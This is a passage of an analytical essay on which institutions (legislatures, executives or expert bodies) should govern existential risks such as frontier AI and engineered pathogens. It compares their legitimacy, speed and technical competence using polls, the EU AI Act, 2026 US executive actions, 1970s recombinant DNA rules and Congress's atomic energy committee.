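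Foreigners and future people did not choose the legislature, which weakens its claim to decide for them, but they did not choose the ministers or the scientists either. One response is to think of government as a trustee. In the fiduciary theory that Rost describes, a state's authority comes from its duty to act in people's interest. The beneficiaries need not choose their trustee, but the arrangement must remain revocable. Future people cannot revoke it, so someone alive today would have to monitor the trustee for them.

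Foreigners at least have governments that can negotiate for them. Scharpf traces the legitimacy of an international agreement back to the national governments and parliaments that accept it. He thinks reasonable voters can ask only that the agreement serve their interests better than having none. Executives conduct these negotiations, so the objection about foreigners is partly a reason to work with foreign ministries as well as legislators.

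The question for future people is whether today's voters and politicians can be brought to care about them. Critics of democracy usually give four reasons for doubt: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate worries, powerful groups with short-term interests, and the fact that future people do not yet exist to press their case. In *Future publics*, a 2013 dissertation that he developed into a 2021 book, the political scientist Michael MacKenzie accepts that democracies create short-term pressures but maintains that they can overcome them. He argues that democracy changes preferences as well as counting them, and that deliberation in small groups favours positions that take other people into account, including future people.

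In *Democracy, Deliberation, and Future-Oriented Collective Action*, MacKenzie adds that a commitment may be harder to abandon when a society has imposed it on itself, and that a collective body stays responsible for a decision after the individuals who made it are gone. The first claim is open to doubt because parties that prefer a looser rule will vote for one, as in the model by Dovis and colleagues. MacKenzie also relies on both elected and unelected institutions, so he does not defend a legislature working alone.

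### Voters who know little

Few voters could judge a virus experiment or a test of an AI model, and politicians who want their votes may pander to them. The philosopher Jason Brennan concludes that voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation. Responding to an older version of this idea, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that guardians ruling in voters' place would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has ever shown. Both could be right about the facts, since voters may be badly informed even if nobody is fit to replace them.

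Cremer and Kemp make a more positive case, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group whose members are individually better but think alike. Hong and Page's model assumes, however, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, so it supports consulting widely about how a pathogen might escape but does not help people who disagree about how much risk a vaccine is worth.

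Cremer and Kemp also point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. But famines and wars hurt voters, who can then punish the government. This feedback is largely missing for a catastrophe that has never happened.

They mention the common complaint that citizens are much too cautious about genetically modified organisms and nuclear power, and they treat this caution as a sign that the public takes catastrophe seriously. Someone who believes that more reactors would have replaced coal and prevented deaths from its smoke would call the caution about nuclear power a harmful mistake. Public caution reduces existential risk only when it is directed at technologies that pose such a risk.

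### Authority on loan

A third objection is that legislatures can delegate authority to experts, who have none of their own. Scharpf observes that independent central banks and regulators make policy choices, but usually under legislation that sets their purposes and the means they may use. Ordinary legislation can reverse their choices or end their independence. On this view, a regulator who refuses a licence for a dangerous experiment is using power that the legislature delegated to her.

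According to Rost, such delegation works because whoever delegates the power can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. A legislature can arrange the monitoring by requiring reports and inspections. Assessment is much harder for existential risk, because years without a catastrophe are poor evidence of good regulation. This is also a problem for the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, on which experts may direct people if following them helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need a track record to tell whether following the experts helps them in this way.

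A parliament can easily take power back from a national regulator, but it is hard to take it back from an international one. A treaty sets the European Central Bank's mandate to keep prices stable, and changing the treaty requires every member state to agree, so a majority of European voters could dislike the bank's policy for decades without being able to alter it. An international regulator of AI or biological research would probably be similarly hard for voters to change.

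A national parliament that abolishes a regulator the day after a fatal decision has acted too late. When there may be no second chance, the legislature has to delegate less power from the start, by writing into the statute what the regulator may never permit.

### Participation, results and procedure

The disagreement so far is partly about where legitimacy comes from. Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from responding to what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their common problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process between input and output. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, output legitimacy from government for the people, and throughput legitimacy from government with the people.

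*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) judges a process on accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Accountability means officials have to provide information to a forum and discuss it there, and may face penalties for misconduct. These standards can conflict. For example, if a body opens its meetings to everyone with an interest, industry representatives may fill them.

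Schmidt and Wood report that scholars often assume good results can offset weak participation, or strong participation can offset poor results, though Scharpf denies that one can fully replace the other. Bad procedure can discredit both participation and results, but good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Schmidt and Wood think procedure is indispensable where results are still unclear, particularly in the short term. Existential risk is an extreme case of this, since the desired result is that no catastrophe occurs.

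Advocates of parliamentary foresight hope that involving legislators will improve participation and procedure. Koskimaa and Raunio explain how this is supposed to work in Finland, where voters elect the members of the Committee for the Future. This gives citizens a link to long-term planning that they would not have if only officials did it. The committee replies publicly to the government's report on the future, and its reply can include binding resolutions. It also consults citizens directly, as in 2013, when it used an online platform to collect their views on a law about off-road traffic.

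The evidence that any of this makes policy more legitimate is thin. Koskimaa and Raunio studied only Finland and relied mainly on 18 interviews, all with people who worked for the committee, the parliament or the Prime Minister's Office. They did not ask citizens whether long-term policy seemed more legitimate to them. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on the public knowing about the committee, which gets little publicity, and they describe its direct effects on policy as "selective at best". Finland's ordinary committees, which handle legislation, maintain what Koskimaa and Raunio call "almost absolute secrecy".

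The table gives a rough score to each venue for decisions about existential risk.

| Venue | Participation | Results | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Strong for citizens, who choose and dismiss its members; absent for foreigners and future people | Weak to moderate, because members know little about most hazards and may pander | Moderate: public debate with an opposition present, but some committees meet in secret |
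| Executive | Moderate: voters choose the leader, directly or indirectly, but not the officials | Moderate: ministries employ specialists but follow the leader's priorities | Weak, unless a statute requires consultation and published reasons |
| Expert body | Weak: it has only what a statute or minister lends it | Fairly strong on technical questions, weak on how much risk people want to bear | Varies most; strong if it must publish its methods and hear objections |

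The scores for results are the least certain because they are based on each venue's knowledge and incentives, not on evidence that it has prevented catastrophes. The scores for procedure are the easiest to change, although procedural reform would not give an expert body its own voters. An executive can keep even its basic rules private, as the White House has done with its framework for testing AI models, but a statute could require it to publish them.

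### Estimating a danger and choosing a limit

The consent argument assumes that people can separate facts about a hazard from judgements about how much of it to accept. To test this assumption, suppose a testing institute concludes that releasing a certain AI model would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that medical discoveries made with the model would save 2,000 lives a year.

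Someone who only compares expected deaths would release the model. Someone else might refuse, arguing that ten million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over centuries, or that the people at risk never agreed to it. The institute's scientists may have opinions about this, but their tests do not make those opinions better than anyone else's. So far the separation holds, and the legislature should set the limit.

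Parliament can set the limit on a risk and leave scientists to estimate its size, but this arrangement begins to fail when the scientists disagree. Suppose parliament has banned the release of any model whose yearly chance of causing a pandemic is above 1 in 10,000, and three teams estimate the chance for a new model at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The average is about 1 in 3,000, which would bar the release, but the middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, which would allow it. The choice between the average and the middle estimate therefore decides the outcome. The average gives great weight to the most worried team, and how much weight a worried minority should get is partly a question of how cautious to be.

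Cremer and Kemp take a middle position. They hold that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, but that researchers can make it more objective by defining terms precisely, stating their assumptions and studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. For the AI model, the institute would publish all three estimates and the reasoning behind them instead of a single verdict. The statute would then need to set both the limit and a rule for cases where estimates conflict or evidence is missing. Otherwise the institute's staff would make part of the political decision, perhaps without noticing.

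### Whom the public trusts to govern AI

On Scharpf's definition, legitimacy depends on what people believe, so surveys are relevant evidence. Most of the recent ones are American and concern AI.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of a nationally representative panel of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems; 78 per cent chose six or higher and 48 per cent chose ten. They were then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above.

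"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Compared with choosing "none of the above", each extra point on the importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 per cent and the US government by about 12 per cent, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9 per cent.

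The question has two drawbacks for comparing venues. It was about operating a system, which is a different job from regulating it, and it grouped Congress, the president and every federal agency into one option, "US government".

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer. In a survey in early October 2026, Navigator asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. The results were:

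- independent experts outside government and the AI industry: 48 per cent
- a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33 per cent
- AI companies: 21 per cent
- an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations: 21 per cent
- none of those listed: 17 per cent

Experts came first, but slightly more than half of the respondents left them out, although each could make three choices. Respondents to other surveys also favoured outside experts and specialised agencies. The polling firm Verasight found that 89 per cent of Americans wanted independent third parties to review companies' most powerful models. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harris poll in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The gap between this figure and Navigator's 33 per cent probably partly reflects how the question was asked, since people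 choosing from a list have to leave out bodies they would accept if asked about each one alone.

Existing elected institutions do worse. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, in which 65 per cent said government had done too little to regulate AI. In the same survey, 52 per cent said the federal government should take the lead rather than state governments, so people can think that Congress has failed so far and still want it to act.

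In a late 2025 poll, Fox News asked who should steer AI development and named Congress as one of the options. Men and voters over 65 preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred to let the technology industry monitor itself.

These results do not show that the public wants experts to decide how much risk everyone should bear. None of the questions separated measuring a danger from setting the limit, and people who name independent experts may only want honest testing. The polls are reasonable evidence of public support for an independent testing body, but weaker evidence of support for a regulator that sets its own limits.

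Trust in government also depends on who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults surveyed in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. The share rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. Between the two surveys, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The tendency to trust government less when the other party is in power may also help to explain why bodies described as "independent" or "bipartisan" do so well in the other polls.

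## Speed: how long laws, executive orders and expert guidance take

People who think legislators have the best claim to set limits on a risk may still doubt that they can do it in time. Supporters of executive action often point out that a president can sign an order within weeks of deciding to act, but the order may impose no legal duties on anyone outside government. The first binding effect, the day on which a person or company acquires a legal duty, is therefore a better measure of speed than the date of signing. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but the makers of general-purpose AI models had no duties under it until August 2025, and officials could not fine them for another year.

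### Where the time goes

A bill needs a sponsor, and in a parliamentary system it usually also needs a place in the government's timetable. The wait before introduction can last for years, and outsiders see little of it, although they see most of the debate. After a minister or member introduces the bill, a committee takes evidence and proposes amendments, each chamber votes, the chambers settle their differences, and a head of state or governor signs. Enforcement often starts later still, because legislators give companies time to prepare and an agency may have to hire inspectors or write detailed rules before anyone can comply.

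An executive order does not need a vote in the legislature. Officials draft it, other departments and government lawyers comment, and the president signs it. Most of the delay comes before the signature, when outsiders cannot easily measure it, and afterwards, while agencies carry out the tasks they were given. Bargaining over the terms also happens out of public view. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that early drafts of one order on AI provided for 90 days of government access to new models before release, while the version President Trump signed provided for 30.

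Delegated rules are slower. Under American law an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments for a month or two, responds to the important ones and publishes a final rule, which usually cannot take effect for at least 30 days. A White House office reviews significant rules at both stages. The process could fit into a year but seldom does. *Workplace Safety and Health* (Government Accountability Office, 2012) examined 58 standards that the federal workplace-safety agency issued between 1981 and 2010, and found that they took more than seven years on average and 19 at the longest. The agency spent much of that time gathering evidence that would survive a lawsuit.

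In an emergency, an agency can issue a rule before taking public comments, but a court may block it. In November 2021 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration did this when it told large employers to require Covid-19 vaccination or weekly tests. The Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later.

Expert guidance needs no vote, so the time it takes depends on how quickly specialists agree. It binds people only when a statute, grant or contract requires them to follow it. Independent experts began drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024, with a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

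### From proposal to binding duty

Times in the table run from the first formal step, except for the Illinois law, where they run from the governor's signature. All times are rounded to the nearest month.

| Measure | Start | Text complete | First binding effect | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 45 months |
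| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Same | Same | Duties 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 51 months; 63 to fines |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Same | Same; amended July 2026 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | 79 months |
| UK frontier AI law | Promise in King's Speech, 17 July 2024 | No bill | None | 29 months so far |
| California, SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
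| New York, RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Same | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 5 to 6 months |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Testing framework finished by 3 August 2026 | Agencies: first tasks due 2 July 2026. Developers: none | 1 month for agencies |
| US company accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Dates agreed 3 December 2026 | None; companies pledge to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | None |
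| US Super Intelligence Force | Announced 4 October 2026 | Charter adopted 15 October 2026 | None | None |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | Asilomar conference, February 1975 | 23 June 1976 | Same day, for laboratories with federal grants | 16 months |
| US bills on recombinant DNA | Introduced 1977 | Lapsed 1978 | None | None |

### The European Union: 39 months to agree, then a wait

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and national ministers and the European Parliament needed three years to agree on the text. The original proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final law included such duties. They took effect 51 months after the proposal and 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

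The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to being in force, and legislators chose to delay fines on makers of general-purpose models for another 24 months, making 63 in total. According to the European Commission, makers of the most advanced models had obligations from August 2025, such as notifying it of those models and reducing systemic risks, but it could not enforce them for another year. Most of the relevant companies signed the code of practice, so a legal duty can change behaviour before it can be enforced.

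Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

Other parts of the law have been delayed. The Act treats AI as high-risk when companies or authorities use it for purposes such as hiring, education or policing. Full duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations for them in 2023. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and AI in products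 such as medical devices and toys has until August 2028. The Council of the EU also gives the late standards as a reason for the change in a recital.

Here the specialists were the slow part. Parliament and ministers had set a date on the assumption that engineers could agree on standards by then, but the engineers needed longer. Any statute that leaves the details to experts carries this risk, because a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

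The postponement did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for existential risk. The amending law also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission proposed the law. The Act's first bans had taken 45 months, so adding to an existing statute can be much quicker than creating one.

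### Britain: a promise without a bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, had described a possible version in February. Under that version, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, companies would have to share test data with the government, tell it when they planned to build systems above a certain capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight.

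The promise had already weakened by the new government's first King's Speech, which sets out ministers' legislative programme. Ministers now said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and they named no AI bill. They still had not introduced one by May 2026, as Jones (2026) notes in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. None of the 27 bills named in the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) is about AI. Ministers can add a bill during the session, but it would have to compete with those 27 for parliamentary time.

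Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024, so it did not lack votes. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Saiegh's figures, which show prime ministers getting about 83 per cent of their bills through, do not cover this kind of failure, because nobody introduced the bill. The previous, Conservative government moved faster in 2023, when it set up a testing body, now the AI Security Institute, without waiting for a statute.

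### Three American states

California took 23 months to bring a frontier AI safety law into effect, counting from its first attempt. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a less strict bill, SB 53. That bill took effect a year after it was introduced, which is fast for a new kind of regulation. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

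New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, after about three months. Governor Kathy Hochul took about twice as long, negotiating changes before she signed it in December. Companies then got a year to prepare.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about six months after signature, but the audits don't begin until 2028, about 18 months after signature.

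These three bills passed, but many others never leave committee, so the average new proposal would do far worse. Still, the three laws show that a legislature can bind frontier developers within a year or two when its leaders and the governor want it to.

### Washington's quick steps in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The release partly inspired a proposed executive order on AI safety, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Trump backed away from that proposal, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two months after Anthropic's announcement.

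The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave agencies 30 days for most of its cyber defence tasks, including issuing binding directives to civilian agencies about their own computer systems. Several departments had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing AI. Under it, developers could ask the government whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, they could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

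The White House met the deadline of 1 August, 60 days after 2 June, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It did not say publicly when companies would start using the voluntary framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Trump signed executive order 14434 on 29 September, as Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. The order shows what a president can and cannot do at once. Officials now have to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, reports and websites. But existing statutes and regulations keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out. Trump could only ask an adviser to draft a new legal definition, which Congress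 would have to pass.

Five days later, Trump used a social media post to announce a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members, who include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

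The accord's four commitments had no dates until 3 December, when task-force members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on some. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the last commitment in looser terms, saying that companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

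If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors seven months after the June order and a year before Illinois requires audits. But a company would meet the deadline even if it hired an auditor on 31 December and gave the auditor little to examine.

Calling the testing framework voluntary may understate the government's influence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework, which the White House had still not published in October, as a "de facto" licensing system. Companies that want federal contracts or fear federal investigations may feel they have little choice but to comply. If so, the executive obtained much of the effect of a licence in two months. Such pressure could be useful in an emergency, but a developer who resisted it would break no rule that a court could enforce.

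### Genetic engineering: guidelines in 1976, no law in 1978

The best-known case of experts acting before legislators is probably that of recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s American biologists learned to put it into *E. coli*, a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread a toxin, resistance to antibiotics or a cancer-causing virus.

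Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in July 1974 asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until they understood the dangers better. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines. The pause had no legal force, but researchers generally observed it. It began as soon as people read the letter, sooner than any statute could have taken effect.

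About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Safer experiments would need ordinary good practice, while riskier ones would need sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought some experiments were too dangerous to do at all.

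An NIH committee met the day after the Asilomar conference ended, yet the guidelines took another 16 months. Critics said the committee's July 1975 draft was weaker than what the conference had agreed. The committee wrote a stricter version in December, and the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing on it in February 1976. He released the final guidelines on 23 June. Expert guidance was slow here, much as legislation is, because people who disagreed about the risk had to agree on one text.

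The guidelines bound any laboratory that wanted NIH money, which covered most university research, but private companies could ignore them. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, concluded that existing law did not clearly cover all recombinant DNA work, and it recommended a new law.

Congress seemed ready to pass a law on recombinant DNA research. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave regulation with the federal health department. They also disagreed about how far towns and states could impose stricter rules. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against the bills, especially Kennedy's.

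New evidence then weakened the case for acting quickly. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Stanley Cohen of Stanford reported experiments suggesting that bacteria could combine foreign DNA in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September. A narrower House bill, which would have temporarily extended the NIH guidelines to everyone, passed one committee in 1978 but never reached a vote of the full House. All the bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

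The NIH acted sooner than Congress, and it relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 as scientists became less worried. Congress might have taken much longer to loosen a statute. But the outcome was good partly because the danger turned out to be small. In 1977, the NIH could not have stopped a company that was growing something dangerous. The case is therefore weaker support for the lesson many people draw from it, that experts should act and legislators should keep out.

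The NIH also had the unusual advantage that nearly everyone doing the research depended on its grants, so it could make its guidance a binding condition of funding without asking Congress for new powers. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so an expert body that published guidelines for them would have no comparable funding to withhold.

One very small elected body did legislate. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for a pause in the riskier experiments. The city appointed a review board of local residents, and the council passed a binding ordinance in February 1977. The process took seven months, less than half the time the NIH had needed after Asilomar, although Cambridge could start from the NIH's finished guidelines.

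### Are executives really faster?

Legislatures can pass laws within days when their members agree that they must. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day giving ministers power to keep a loss-making company's blast furnaces running. The US Congress passed a banking law in a single day in March 1933, though most members had not seen a printed copy.

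Britain could legislate quickly in 2020 because officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic to adapt and the emergency was plain to everyone. A legislature may get no such warning before an existential catastrophe, or may get it too late to act. Speed also reduces scrutiny, because members who vote on a long bill after a few days cannot have examined most of it.

Executives act quickly mainly when they direct their own staff, spend money they already have or ask for voluntary cooperation. The American sequence of 2026 consists almost entirely of such steps. To impose duties on outsiders, an executive usually needs statutory power, and it has to consult, give reasons and prepare for a lawsuit. Workplace-safety standards have taken an average of seven years, longer than the EU took to reach enforceable duties on general-purpose AI models.

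Existing statutory power helps but does not guarantee speed. Britain had passed a general law on workplace safety in 1974, so ministers needed no new act to regulate genetic engineering, but the rules requiring laboratories to notify the authorities of their experiments took effect only in August 1978, more than three years after Asilomar. Those rules covered private companies, whereas the US Congress never passed a law extending such rules to them.

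Executives are therefore faster at starting a policy, but they have no consistent advantage in making it binding. California placed duties on frontier developers within a year of SB 53's introduction, while the federal steps between June and December 2026 placed none on them.

### The pace of frontier AI

AI has changed a great deal during even the shorter of these delays. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Two months later, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on its test of abstract reasoning. In November 2026, some weeks before the Act was due to take effect, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on the same test.

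AI hacking ability, the subject of Order 14409, advanced almost as fast as the government acted. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. Even a 60-day deadline was too long for one important release, because Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use a week after Trump signed the order.

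Delays matter more because AI is quickly getting cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of using a given ability falls about 1.5-fold during a 60-day executive deadline, 13-fold during the year that SB 53 took, and 110-fold during the RAISE Act's 22 months.

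Delay matters most for laws that depend on a fixed threshold. New York's law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the time it takes effect, smaller companies may be able to offer abilities that only the largest had when legislators introduced the bill. A general duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release would become outdated more slowly, as would a threshold that officials can update, as the Commission can under the AI Act.

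A law that took years to make can still require quick action once it is in force. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's will require reports within 72 hours.

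## Technical competence: where legislators and officials get their knowledge

An incident report that reaches a government within 72 hours is useful only if somebody there can understand and act on it. Competence here means having staff who can judge evidence, access to information that governments or companies keep secret, and a process for turning findings into decisions.

Suppose an AI company's tests suggest that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A health or security agency can employ a virologist for twenty years and clear her to read intelligence about weapons. If a statute lets the agency inspect companies, she can also demand the test results. She then reports to a director or minister who may already have the power to act. Reporting is often the weak step, because a superior with other priorities can ignore her report without anyone outside knowing.

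A legislative committee is usually worse equipped. Its few staff cover many subjects and often leave after a few years for better-paid jobs. It can summon the company's head, and many committees can compel documents, but someone has to know which documents to ask for. Members of the US Congress may see classified material because of the office they hold, but their aides need security clearances, so a member may have to read a secret report without the aide who could explain it. Even if the committee reaches a firm conclusion, a majority of colleagues who did not hear the evidence must still vote for a bill or a budget. But most hearings are public, which makes findings harder to suppress.

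### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once overcame most of these problems for a single technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of nuclear technology from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The committee could hire its own staff and consultants, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Defense Department for its nuclear work.

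Members of the Joint Committee could object to a decision while officials were still considering it, whereas most committees learn of a decision when an agency announces it. The committee could also send the same bill to both chambers, where few other members had the clearance or the knowledge to challenge it. In a 1963 study, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal said they thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

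Its members were not scientists. Chet Holifield, who served on it for almost three decades, had owned a menswear shop. The members learned by serving for years, asking questions and visiting sites. In late 1960 several of them toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft that were ready to fly, guarded in one case by a single young American sentry. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. This may be the clearest case of legislators reducing the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war, and they could do it only because they had a right to see the bases.

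Their right to information also exposed a safety dispute at home. In 1956 a group of electricity companies wanted to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough evidence that it could run safely there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the report confidential. One commissioner disagreed and told a congressional hearing about the report, and the Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, took up the case. The following year Congress required the commission to publish its safety advisers' reports on reactors. Anderson could not stop the reactor, which opened in the 1960s. It partly melted down in 1966, but no one was harmed.

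Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was knowledgeable but not generally cautious. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the committee, and his staff director, William Borden, pressed President Truman to go ahead. Truman approved the work in January 1950, though he had other reasons as well, including the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949.

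The committee also promoted the industry it oversaw. Members complained that the commission was too slow to build power stations. Insurers would cover only $60 million of the damage from a reactor accident, so the committee designed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and freed the companies from any liability beyond the total. A commission study that year put the property damage from the worst accident at up to $7 billion, so victims could have received as little as eight cents on the dollar.

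Members who spend years working on a technology tend to believe in it, and some have voters who depend on it. Anderson represented New Mexico, home of Los Alamos. Albert Gore represented Tennessee, which had the Oak Ridge laboratory, and Henry Jackson represented Washington, which had the Hanford plutonium works. Because other members deferred to the committee, few people in Congress could challenge it.

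By the early 1970s the public had turned against nuclear power, a reversal that Baumgartner and Jones traced. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to a new regulator and promotion to a separate agency. At the start of 1977 the House took away the committee's power over bills, and Congress abolished the committee later that year. Several committees inherited its work, but none was as close to the industry or knew as much about nuclear weapons.

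### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Members had recently argued with the Nixon administration over missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and had relied on the administration's own figures. The office worked for Congress as a whole, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, approved its studies.

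A typical study took 18 months to two years. Staff assembled a panel that included critics and supporters of the technology, sent drafts to outside reviewers and set out several options for Congress without recommending one. The office had about 140 permanent employees, hired many outside specialists on contract, and produced some 750 reports and papers before it closed. Its last budgets were about $22 million a year, around 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself.

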